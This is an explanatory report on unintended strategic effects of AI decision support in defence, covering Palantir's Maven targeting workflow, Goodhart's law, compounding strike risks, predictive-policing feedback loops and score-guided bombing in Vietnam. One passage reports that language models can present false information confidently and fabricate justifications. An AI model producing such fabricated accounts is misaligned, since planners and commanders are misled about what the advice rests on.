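# Unintended strategic effects of automated decision support in security and defence

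## What is automated decision support, and what counts as a strategic effect?

A decision support system is software that organises information and offers assessments, rankings or options to a person, who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to watch airspace, plan supplies, draft intelligence reports and choose targets. Hospitals use them too. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) singles out medicine among the fields outside defence, and traces the systems back to the 1970s. Early systems relied on decision trees, which are branching sequences of questions that specialists wrote by hand. Many newer ones contain models that learn patterns from large amounts of data, and these are usually what people in a headquarters mean by "AI".

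An autonomous weapon differs from decision support in that, once a person has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Both may use the same technique. An image-recognition model can be part of an anti-tank missile that locks on to a target by itself, as in a South Korean weapon that Wood and colleagues describe, or it can mark a vehicle on an analyst's screen and leave the rest to the analyst. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, argue that the long international debate about autonomous weapons has overshadowed decision support, which may have more influence on how force is used. They are also wary of the word "support", because it presumes that the software helps. People may accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) or reject it even when it is more reliable than their own judgement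 (algorithm aversion).

### Six functions, four kinds of output

No single definition of AI-based decision support is generally accepted. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes it by six functions, and a system must perform all six to qualify.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
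|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Collects and connects data of many kinds, close to real time | Drone images, position reports, weather, social media feeds |
| Generate | Produces information fitted to one user's role | For an artillery officer: likely threats, and the units best able to engage them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer's screen for one assigned task |
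| Automate | Carries out routine steps after a decision | Sending a fire order in the right format |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture | Filtering by security clearance |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older systems | A link to the Army's artillery control software |

The "generate" function produces advice using only the data staff have entered. If nobody has entered data about a round of ceasefire talks, the talks cannot change a target's rank on a list.

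The advice takes four forms: detections, predictions, rankings and recommended plans. A detection is a claim about what is there now, such as "this shape is a tank". Deep-learning models trained on images that people have labelled produce most of the detections in current systems, and related models pick words out of radio traffic. Someone can often check a detection by looking again.

The quality of a prediction depends at least as much on its subject as on the technique used. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's range, which a fixed formula calculates from fuel and speed, always giving the same answer for the same inputs. Forecasting which artillery unit will run short of ammunition takes more data but still concerns things that staff can count. Forecasting what an enemy will do is harder. In a summary of its advice to commanders, CSET warns that human interactions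 lack accurate models and directly observed data, and that some uncertainty about an enemy's next move will remain whatever the software.

A ranking sorts people, places or objects by a score. Staff can write the scoring rule, or a machine-learning model can derive it from data. Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly from journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, reportedly combines patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. In war, the measure behind a ranking is nearly always a proxy, a countable quantity such as targets destroyed that stands in for an aim such as security. The top item is then locally optimal, meaning that it is the best by the chosen measure within the options, area and period that the analysis covers.

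The most ambitious output is a recommended plan. Planners call each candidate plan a course of action and compare it with others before the commander chooses. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide this work into four steps: staff analyse the mission and its constraints, develop feasible options, test them, and settle on one. The testing may use computer simulation or a wargame, a structured exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides and face the consequences. Some staffs add a red team, a group that challenges the plan, often from the opponent's point of view.

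Decision support systems can use several techniques. Systems built from the written rules of military doctrine are easy to explain but slow to adapt. End-to-end models learn to map raw data directly to an output, and their users often cannot say why a given output appeared. Large language models can quickly draft several courses of action and the accompanying briefing, but CSET cautions that they can also present false information with confidence and fabricate justifications. Allocating aircraft to missions resembles a parcel company's scheduling problem, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect similar algorithms to work. Outsiders can hardly tell how mature any complete planning system is, since most of the technical detail is secret, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

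### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented military system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested the current platform in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. In 2024 the installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Park and colleagues cite reports that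 the platform now includes Anthropic's language model, Claude, to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. The head of the agency then in charge of it counted 20,000 active users in 2025. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a senior Pentagon official, James Mazol, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, an increase he linked to the war against Iran. These are round numbers from officials and may not all be counts of the same thing. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that from 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands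 covered. NATO bought a version in 2025, and TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* describes a five-year Polish contract worth about $300 million. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, named after the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among Maven's newer uses.

Almost every account of Maven includes the same comparison. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, wrote that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Her study draws on an exercise her team attended and on interviews, not attributed by name, with current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors who worked on Maven. She gives no count of targets, errors or hours for the comparison. Mikolic-Torreira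 and Probasco repeat it two years later as an established result. In Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Palantir's chief architect for Maven gives the same numbers, saying only that he "saw stats".

The claim first appeared publicly in a study that relied heavily on people who ran or built the system, and the supplier now repeats it. It may well be roughly right. But the corps refined Maven in exercises, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war, and a saving in labour doesn't show whether the targets were worth striking. Probasco adds that Army leaders hope to make a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. If 20 people shared the work evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

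### From sensor report to approval

Suppose a drone films a rocket launcher under some trees. A computer-vision model finds the shape, and Maven draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The software has already shaped the analyst's choice, because the analyst looks at the box and may overlook a second launcher that the model missed. If the analyst confirms the identification, an operator moves the detection into a targeting workflow with a few mouse clicks, a step that Stanley showed in a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*.

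Staff then narrow the candidates to lawful, valid targets and put them in order of priority. If software suggests the order, it influences which targets the commander considers first, and perhaps which ones the commander never considers. Staff next choose a weapon. One Maven tool proposes an aircraft or launcher and a munition for each target, and the user compares the proposals by time to strike and other practical constraints. The display outlines friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, but staff have to remember any considerations it doesn't show.

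The request goes up the chain of command, and a person approves or refuses it. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That describes the approval step accurately enough, but the officer chooses only from the options left by the detection model, the ranking and the weapon proposals. After approval, the software sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery, and analysts later examine the damage. Their findings inform the next round of targeting. This creates a feedback loop, because acting on one assessment changes the data for the next.

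American doctrine, as described by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, allows 72 hours for planned air strikes, from guidance to the start of execution. Planners spend the first 12 hours turning the commander's objectives into a written directive. They develop and rank targets over the next 24, match them with weapons and aircraft in an overlapping stage of 30 hours, and write the orders in another six. The campaign's wider purpose enters the process mainly through the directive. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see high value for AI in nominating targets, allocating aircraft and writing orders, but they leave the opening stage to a separate study because it is primarily strategic planning.

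### Levels of war and second-order effects

The Marine Corps message that Vincent reports describes Maven as integrating "strategic, operational, and tactical data". These are the three levels at which soldiers analyse war. The tactical level concerns single engagements, the operational level the campaigns that link them, and the strategic level the political aims that the campaigns serve.

A strike can succeed at the tactical and operational levels but fail at the strategic level, as an invented case shows. A government is fighting a rebellion and wants a neighbouring state to stay out of it. The army's software ranks a fuel depot near the border first among forty targets, and aircraft destroy it, which is a tactical success. Rebel vehicles run out of fuel and the army retakes a valley, which is an operational gain. But lorry drivers from the neighbouring state died in the fire, and its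 government, under pressure at home, sends troops across the border, which is a strategic disaster.

The burnt fuel is a direct effect. The neighbour's intervention is a second-order effect, which is a consequence of reactions to an action, or of further reactions to those. The intervention is also an escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. An effect is strategic if it changes the chances of achieving the political aim, even if the software was used by a junior officer in a small engagement. A strategic effect can be welcome or unwelcome, and it may be unintended.

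Three faults could cause the same bad outcome. First, the advice may have been factually wrong because the "depot" was actually a dairy. Such errors come from poor data or from conditions unlike those the model was trained on. Soldiers in Probasco's study noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Wrong information can also do strategic damage without AI, as when NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

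Alternatively, the advice was right but too narrow. The target was a depot, its loss hurt the rebels, and no other target on the list ranked higher by enemy fuel destroyed. But that measure did not account for the neighbour. Sharper images and more training pictures would not have changed the ranking, so an accuracy test cannot reveal the fault.

The remaining possibility is that the software did not cause the failure. The neighbour may have decided on war a month earlier, or the commander might have bombed the depot without the software. To blame the system, an investigator has to show that its advice changed the decision and that the decision changed the outcome, and the records that would settle the first point are usually secret. Nadibaidze and colleagues concede that, in their own cases, it is hard without privileged access to identify the precise part a system played in a particular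 use of force.

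## How can a recommendation be the best one on its own terms and still harm the strategy?

When software ranks targets, it calculates a score for each option and recommends the one with the highest score. Nobody can calculate in advance how much an option will really contribute to the political aim, because that depends on how other people will respond. The recommendation can therefore be the best by its score and still harm the strategy, which happens if doing nothing would have served the aim better.

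Even if every number in a ranked list of options is correct, the top option can be the wrong one for five reasons. The measure may be a proxy for the goal, the calculation may cover too short a period, or it may assume an opponent who does not react. Staff may judge actions one at a time although their risks add up, and the list may not include the best option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the relation between a measure M and a goal G as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between them. A small average discrepancy offers little protection, because the discrepancy that matters is that of the top-ranked option.

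### A proxy in place of the aim

Suppose an army fighting a rebellion can carry out one of two strikes. Strike A would remove 10 fighters and strike B would remove 4. Software that ranks strikes by fighters removed puts A first, and both figures are accurate. But A would also kill villagers, and 14 of their relatives would join the rebels, while B would lead to only 1 new recruit. The rebels would therefore end up with 4 more fighters after A and 3 fewer after B.

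In this example ξ is the number of recruits, and it can change the order of the options only if it differs between them. If both strikes brought 14 recruits, A would still rank above B (−4 against −10), although both would be worse than doing nothing. If B brings 1 recruit, the strikes tie when A brings 7, with each worth +3. If A brings fewer than 7, the narrow ranking is right. Pointing out that strikes make enemies is therefore not enough to show that A was the wrong choice.

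A proxy score helped to choose bombing targets in South Vietnam. The problem with proxies is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original regularity may be genuine but holds only under the institutions that existed when people collected the data.

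*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which the link between a proxy and a goal can break. In the regressional variant, the option with the highest score tends to be one whose score is much too high, so the top-ranked strike usually achieves less than its score predicts, even if the scores are right on average. In the extremal variant, the score lies outside the range in which people observed the link. Strikes on groups of five in the hills may reliably weaken a rebellion, while a strike on a gathering of two hundred in a town may not. In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. If quiet radios normally indicate weak rebels, jamming the radios produces quiet but leaves the rebels as strong as before. In the adversarial variant, someone with other aims exploits the measure, as when rebels park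 broken lorries where drones will count them.

Under Goodhart's law, optimising a measure does not always harm the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the result depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. If both the discrepancies and the goal follow a bell curve, the link between measure and goal weakens among the top-scoring options, but extremely slowly. If very large discrepancies are common enough, the link turns negative and pushing the measure higher lowers the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that optimising the measure stays useful when extreme values are more common in the goal than in the discrepancy.

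El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for cases where extreme discrepancies between the measure and the goal are frequent. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, choosing only from a group smaller than the top 49% of options can do harm. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Picking the first of forty targets means taking the top 2.5%, which by their formula requires a correlation of about 0.9997. They used no military data, and their rule assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. The errors in strike scores may be distributed differently. Still, frequent extremes are plausible in war, where most strikes anger few people but a rare one brings in a neighbouring state.

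### A count that stops too early

The recruits in the example join over the months after the strike. Suppose A's 14 recruits arrive at two a month for seven months, and B's single recruit arrives in the first month.

| Months after the strike | Net result of A | Net result of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | +3 |
| 3 | +4 | +3 |
| 4 | +2 | +3 |
| 5 | 0 | +3 |
| 7 | −4 | +3 |

A staff that reviews its strikes after three months will conclude, correctly by its own records, that the software was right, while a staff that waits until the fourth month will conclude that it was wrong. Replacing the proxy with a better measure doesn't solve the problem, because both staffs already subtract recruits correctly and differ only in when they stop counting.

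However, a longer period makes it harder to isolate the effects of a strike. Over seven months, the rebels may also gain recruits because of a failed harvest, and the army can no longer tell which of them joined because of strike A. A short period makes the strike's immediate effects clearer but leaves out later ones.

### An opponent who does not react

Software may estimate that destroying a bridge would delay rebel supplies by ten days and destroying a railway junction would delay them by five, so it recommends the bridge. The ten-day estimate is accurate if the rebels' lorries keep to the road as they did before the strike. After the bridge falls, however, the rebels switch to boats and lose only two days. Destroying the junction would have delayed them longer because they had no substitute for it.

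Clausewitz wrote that in war generally, "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts." *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) builds on that passage in discussing John Boyd's model of command as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It argues that restricting automation to tactical decisions will do little to contain its strategic effects, partly because small disputes between connected states can have large consequences. The argument is theoretical, and the article does not estimate how often such effects occur.

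*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan for an automated shield against missiles. Parnas pointed out that programmers must make assumptions about the characteristics of enemy weapons and decoys, and that an enemy can change some of these on the day of battle. Even good records of an opponent's past behaviour do not help much if the opponent has a reason to act differently. Some models include the opponent's reaction, but someone has to supply the opponent's aims.

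### Risks that add up

Suppose each strike near a border has a 1% chance of provoking the neighbouring state, and headquarters allows a risk of up to 2% per strike. If the risks are independent, the chance of carrying out 100 strikes without provoking the neighbour is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one provocation therefore passes 50% at the 69th strike and reaches about 63% by the 100th, even though every strike is within the limit.

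If headquarters had meant the 2% limit to cover the whole campaign, two strikes would have reached it. Keeping 100 strikes within that limit would require a risk of about one in 5,000 for each strike. A commander may reasonably accept a 63% risk for a large enough gain, but under the per-strike rule no one is asked to make that choice.

Independence is a strong assumption here, since all 100 strikes concern the same neighbour. In every row below, each strike on its own still carries a 1% risk.

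| How the risks are related | Chance of at least one provocation in 100 strikes |
|---|---|
| The neighbour would respond to any strike or to none, with a 1% chance of the former | 1% |
| The neighbour is either tolerant (0% per strike) or touchy (2% per strike), with even odds | 43% |
| The strikes are independent | 63% |
| Exactly one of the 100 targets would provoke the neighbour, and nobody knows which | 100% |

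A 1% risk per strike is almost no guide to the risk of the whole campaign unless someone also explains where the risk comes from. The risk per strike may also change. If public anger raises it to 2% for the second fifty strikes, every strike still stays within the limit, but the risk over the whole campaign reaches 78%. A run of quiet weeks can also mislead, because it is consistent with both a neighbour that tolerates the strikes and one that would respond if they continued.

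Direct damage can combine in a similar way. Destroying one of a town's two bridges causes a detour, but destroying both cuts the town off from its hospital. A list that scores each bridge on the assumption that the other still stands will understate the harm of destroying both.

### Options that nobody listed

Software that ranks only strikes will always recommend a strike, even when not striking would be better. If B were removed from the first example, the software would recommend A, with a net result of −4, although leaving the rebels alone would have given 0. Adding "wait" or "offer talks" to the list is not enough. Waiting removes no fighters, so it will always come last if options are ranked by the number of fighters removed. The software also needs a measure under which these alternatives could rank first.

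Large language models can quickly produce long lists of options, but the options can still share one assumption. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) describes how he and other planners at US Forces Japan used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, to draft a campaign plan. The command has to combine military readiness, alliance management and diplomacy. The models produced a series of orderly frameworks, but each failed in some way, usually by placing one of the command's roles beneath another.

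The planners finally recommended none of these frameworks. They advised the commander to accept three separate roles with separate priorities, although this left the plan structurally inconsistent. Every draft had assumed a single organising idea, and further drafts would probably have done the same. Denzel writes from his own experience and reports no trial comparing staffs working with and without the models.

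### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Advice can also change the data by which people later judge it. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this case to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. For example, a forecast of crime in one street may send police there and deter the crime.

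In an invented example, an army uses a forecast of the daily chance of an ambush on a road to decide how many patrols to send. If the forecast is 20%, the army sends few patrols and rebels attack on 70% of days. If it is 80%, heavy patrols cut attacks to 30% of days, so both forecasts are wrong. If the attack rate falls in a straight line between those points, a forecast of 50% would match the attack rate exactly.

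As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, economists showed in 1954 that some forecast will remain accurate after it is published, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. But the army should prefer the inaccurate forecast of 80%, because it brings attacks down to 30% of days, while the accurate forecast leaves them at 50%. Choosing the forecast by accuracy would therefore give convoys the worse result.

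In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that efficient methods can always find forecasts that match outcomes, even when the forecasts shape those outcomes. He also proves that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, a forecaster could give every district a 50% chance of attack, and patrols might respond in a way that leads to attacks in half the districts. The forecast would be correct but wouldn't help anyone decide where to send patrols.

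Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining the model. Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining settles down if the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. Their condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is the strength of that response, γ is how sharply the model's error curves upward around its best fit, and β is how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of that error. If the condition fails, retraining can swing back and forth forever. For example, when a model marks a road as dangerous, convoys avoid it and no attacks occur there. The next model is trained on that data and marks the road as safe, so the convoys return and the rebels attack them.

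When retraining stops changing the model, the model is the best fit to the data its own use generates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken this state to an echo chamber, because those data give no reason to doubt the model. A different model might still lead to better outcomes, but the data it would generate do not exist until someone uses it.

### Predictive policing in Oakland

Crime forecasting is an example of such a feedback loop. PredPol, an American company, sold software that selected small areas of a city for police to patrol each day. Its algorithm, adapted from earthquake research, temporarily raises the expected number of crimes in a place after each recorded crime, just as a tremor raises the expected number of aftershocks.

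Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents that matches the city's demographics. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

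For every day of 2011, the researchers recorded which squares of the map the algorithm would have picked for extra patrols. It would have subjected black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. The researchers then simulated feedback by raising the number of crimes observed by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and adding those crimes to its data. Over the year, the gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and other areas widened. The algorithm was predicting the crimes that police would learn about, and it may have done that well.

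The 20% was an assumption, and no officer in Oakland acted on these forecasts. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime, precisely because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This objection weakens the study as a description of PredPol's product more than as a demonstration of what the algorithm does with selective records. Others objected that the software learned from crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports.

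*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop mathematically, using an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the district without a patrol add no balls.

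If the two districts have equal crime rates, their long-run shares of patrols depend on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the system never detects that the districts are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the second district's share tends towards 100% over an unlimited run, but the drift can be very slow. In a rough calculation that uses the same urn, ignores chance and starts with ten balls of each colour, the first district still gets more than a quarter of patrols after a million recorded crimes.

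Discarding old data can speed up this feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted every day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the district with more of it, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols, reduced the error but did not remove it.

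Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes before they are fed to the model, and discarding more where police go more often. With that filter, the urn settled near the correct share, and PredPol's algorithm fluctuated around it. But their proof assumes that reported and discovered crimes both follow true crime rates. They acknowledge that real reporting is uneven, and that their correction might then fail.

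An army can get into the same loop if it sends drones to places where drones have already found targets. It may also have fewer residents willing to phone in reports from elsewhere. The comparison has limits, since a strike can destroy what the next flight would have recorded, which may weaken the loop.

### Don't human staffs make the same mistakes?

Even without software, officers can chase a count, stop counting too soon or forget to consider talks. Lum and Isaac accept that human analysts often worked from the same police records and that discriminatory patrols often followed.

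PredPol's founders offered some evidence for this objection in a study of Los Angeles data (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). According to The Markup's (2021) summary of the founders' research, the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the areas. The founders had a commercial interest in that result, and one would also expect similar rates if the analysts and the software relied on the same biased records. Still, the comparison counts against any claim that automation always makes such bias worse.

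The stronger case against automation is that it increases the number of strikes a staff can prepare. If each strike near the border carries an independent 1% risk of provoking the neighbour, as above, a staff that can prepare five runs a 5% risk. If software lets the same staff prepare 100, the risk is 63%, even though no single judgement has become worse. Software can also search far more combinations than a planning team, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that Goodhart effects grow as a proxy is optimised more powerfully.

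Faster decisions add to the damage because the consequences of each strike still take just as long to appear. In the example of the recruits, four months pass before the army can tell from its records that B was the better choice. By then, an army carrying out one strike like A each week would have made about 17, and one striking daily about 120. If each strike gave the rebels a net gain of four fighters, they would gain 68 at the weekly rate and 480 at the daily rate. Army leaders who hope for a thousand targeting decisions an hour would need to recognise such mistakes well before the recruits join.

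Analysts who rely on the same model also share its errors. Suppose that 100 analysts each misjudge the number of recruits by about five, some too high and some too low, independently of one another. The average of their estimates will be off by around half a recruit. If all 100 rely on one model that is five too low, the average will be off by five. The real difference is smaller, because human staffs with the same training share errors too. Engineers can also correct a shared model once for everybody, as with the filter for patrol data, but they have to notice the error first. Colleagues who all see the same number are less likely to start the argument that would expose it.

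Software can also make unfinished thinking look complete. Lum and Isaac argue that a police chief who once had to justify where patrols went can now point to a system that seems scientific and neutral. Denzel describes a similar problem with written plans. Before language models, a staff that had not settled its priorities often struggled to write a coherent document, which forced a discussion. A model can balance every objective in well-ordered prose within minutes, and Denzel has seen staffs treat such drafts as though somebody had made the decision. He still recommends using the models, provided planners bring the commander several drafts and mark where each one fails.

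## What happened when a computed score helped to choose bombing targets in South Vietnam?

In the last three years of their war in Vietnam, American forces used a computed security score to help choose where to bomb. The score came from the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated how safe each hamlet (a small rural settlement) was from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) used a quirk in the score's arithmetic to measure the effects of the bombing. They found that the bombing strengthened the insurgents and weakened the South Vietnamese government, which the United States was trying to build up.

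### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had used operations research at the Ford Motor Company and brought it to the Pentagon. His department fed field reports into mainframe computers in Saigon and Washington. In 1967, American district advisers began rating each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Two studies in 1968 showed that these ratings did not always match actual conditions, so the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective measure.

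The revised system had 169 questions on security, politics and the economy, some asked monthly and others quarterly. From July 1969, district advisers and their subordinates answered them with South Vietnamese officials, using visits to hamlets and interviews with residents. They collected no data where the insurgents were in control, about 3% of cases. David Donovan, a former officer, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers rushed or delegated the job and inflated the answers over time. Dell and Querubin doubt that this was typical, because scores tended to fall in the years they studied.

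Most of the questions belonged to one of 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel, the program started by treating the five security classes as equally likely. After each answer, it applied Bayes's rule by multiplying the probability of each class by the chance that a hamlet of that class would get that answer, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. It then used these probabilities to calculate an average, with A worth 5 points and E worth 1, and rounded it to the nearest whole number. Finally, it combined the 19 rounded numbers, two or three at a time, into one overall score.

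In an invented example, an A hamlet has a 90% chance of giving a reassuring answer, a B 70%, a C 50%, a D 30% and an E 10%. After three reassuring answers the average is 4.45, which rounds to 4, a B. A fourth raises it to 4.60, which rounds to 5, an A.

Rounding scores before combining them could reverse the order of two hamlets. The program rounded the scores from two submodels, averaged them, and rounded the average down. A hamlet with scores of 4.70 and 4.49, rounded to 5 and 4, therefore received a B. A hamlet with 4.50 on both received an A, although its unrounded average was lower.

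The computer never printed or saved the unrounded figures, and its reports gave only the overall grade for individual hamlets, so planners could not see how close a hamlet had come to the next grade. The probabilities used to calculate the grade were rough. For one submodel, the designers surveyed field officers, got widely differing answers, dropped the most extreme and averaged the rest. Large changes in the score followed real changes in security, but whether a hamlet landed just above or just below a threshold was close to arbitrary.

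### How the score influenced bombing

An Air Force history from 1969 lists hamlet security as one of several considerations in planning the week's air strikes, along with the military goals for the region, the safety of friendly forces, the location of combat battalions and enemy movements. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence, and corps commanders planned most strikes in advance under a quota. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before they could assign an aircraft. As the air war accelerated, the military shortened this procedure so that planners could assign many more aircraft.

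Much about the targeting process is still secret, but strike records show that the score affected where strikes fell. In a given month, the weakest A hamlets had about a 5% chance of a strike near their homes, and the strongest B hamlets about 10%. The chance rose from about 25% to 30% between the weakest Bs and the strongest Cs, and from about 55% to nearly 75% between the weakest Ds and the strongest Es. Only the threshold between C and D made no visible difference.

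The score assessed how secure a hamlet was. It did not estimate what a strike would do there, and the assumption that bombing would help came from planners.

### Comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold

Dell and Querubin compared hamlets whose scores fell just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above it. A hamlet at 4.49 and one at 4.51 are practically the same, but the first received a worse grade and, on average, more bombs. The method therefore resembles an experiment that assigns the extra bombing at random. Comparing bombed hamlets with all the others would be misleading, because planners may have bombed places where the insurgency was already growing.

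To find how far each hamlet's score was from the nearest threshold, the researchers had to reconstruct the score's lost decimals. The answers used to compute the scores survived on computer tapes that lawyers had subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM, and the probability tables were found in uncatalogued documents at Fort McNair, an Army post in Washington. The main comparison covers about 12,200 hamlets from 1970 to 1972, each included only the first time it came near a threshold.

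In the quarter after the score came out, hamlets just below a threshold were hit by strikes in a larger share of months than hamlets just above it. The difference was 5.4 percentage points, and the average share was 28%. Before that, the two groups had similar levels of bombing and insurgent activity. Falling below the threshold did not immediately change the use of ground troops, naval attacks, local defence forces or development teams, so the later differences probably came from air strikes, although the strike records also include artillery fire.

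In a 1969 pilot run, the computer calculated the scores, but nobody sent them to planners. If hamlets below a threshold had differed in some hidden way that attracted bombs, the 1969 scores should also have predicted bombing. They did not, which suggests that the extra strikes in later years happened because planners saw the grades.

### What the bombing did

Between a given score and the American withdrawal, the average hamlet had strikes in 26% of months. The table shows the estimated effect of strikes at that rate, compared with no strikes. The ranges are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

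| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village has an active guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Insurgents' political organisation is active | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Insurgents attack local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |
| Insurgents extort money or goods from residents | 27% | +23 | +2 to +44 |
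| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 | −47 to −2 |
| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 | −32 to −1 |
| Households take part in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 | −27 to 0 |

The direction of these effects is much more certain than their size. Over the whole period, a score below a threshold added only 4.4 points of bombing, so the figures in the table are about six times the differences measured at the threshold. This scaling is valid only if each additional strike did as much harm as the last. For guerrilla squads, the measured difference was only about 4.5 points.

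The bombing led more residents to join the insurgency, rather than just moving insurgents from one place to another. Village guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so an increase in squads meant more local recruits. Nearby hamlets changed little, and any change tended to be for the worse too. Some American strategists had hoped that residents would leave for the cities, but they did not do so in large numbers.

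Most of these outcomes come from the same questionnaires as the score, and advisers might have exaggerated insurgent activity to justify the bombing. But separate military records show more American operations near heavily bombed hamlets as the war went on. In surveys by South Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a threshold reported more insurgent terrorism and rated the police as less effective. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) also found that bombing in September 1969 increased insurgent activity over the next few months. They used insurgent activity in July and August to isolate the effect of the bombing, but Dell and Querubin object that earlier activity probably predicts later activity whether or not bombs fall.

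American officials had expected the opposite. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, argued that reprisals would deter guerrilla warfare by making its consequences harsher. Leaflets that Dell and Querubin reproduce told villagers to "Ask the Viet Cong to leave the village", and warned that aircraft would bomb them again if they harboured insurgents. But unarmed villagers could hardly evict armed men, so good behaviour offered little protection. The bombing was also inaccurate. Half of the bombs from the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet (136 metres) from the target.

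Dell and Querubin think that anger at civilian deaths probably explains more of the backlash than economic hardship does, since the economic effects were weaker and came later. Their economic data are poor, though, so they do not rule out that some people joined because they had lost their livelihoods.

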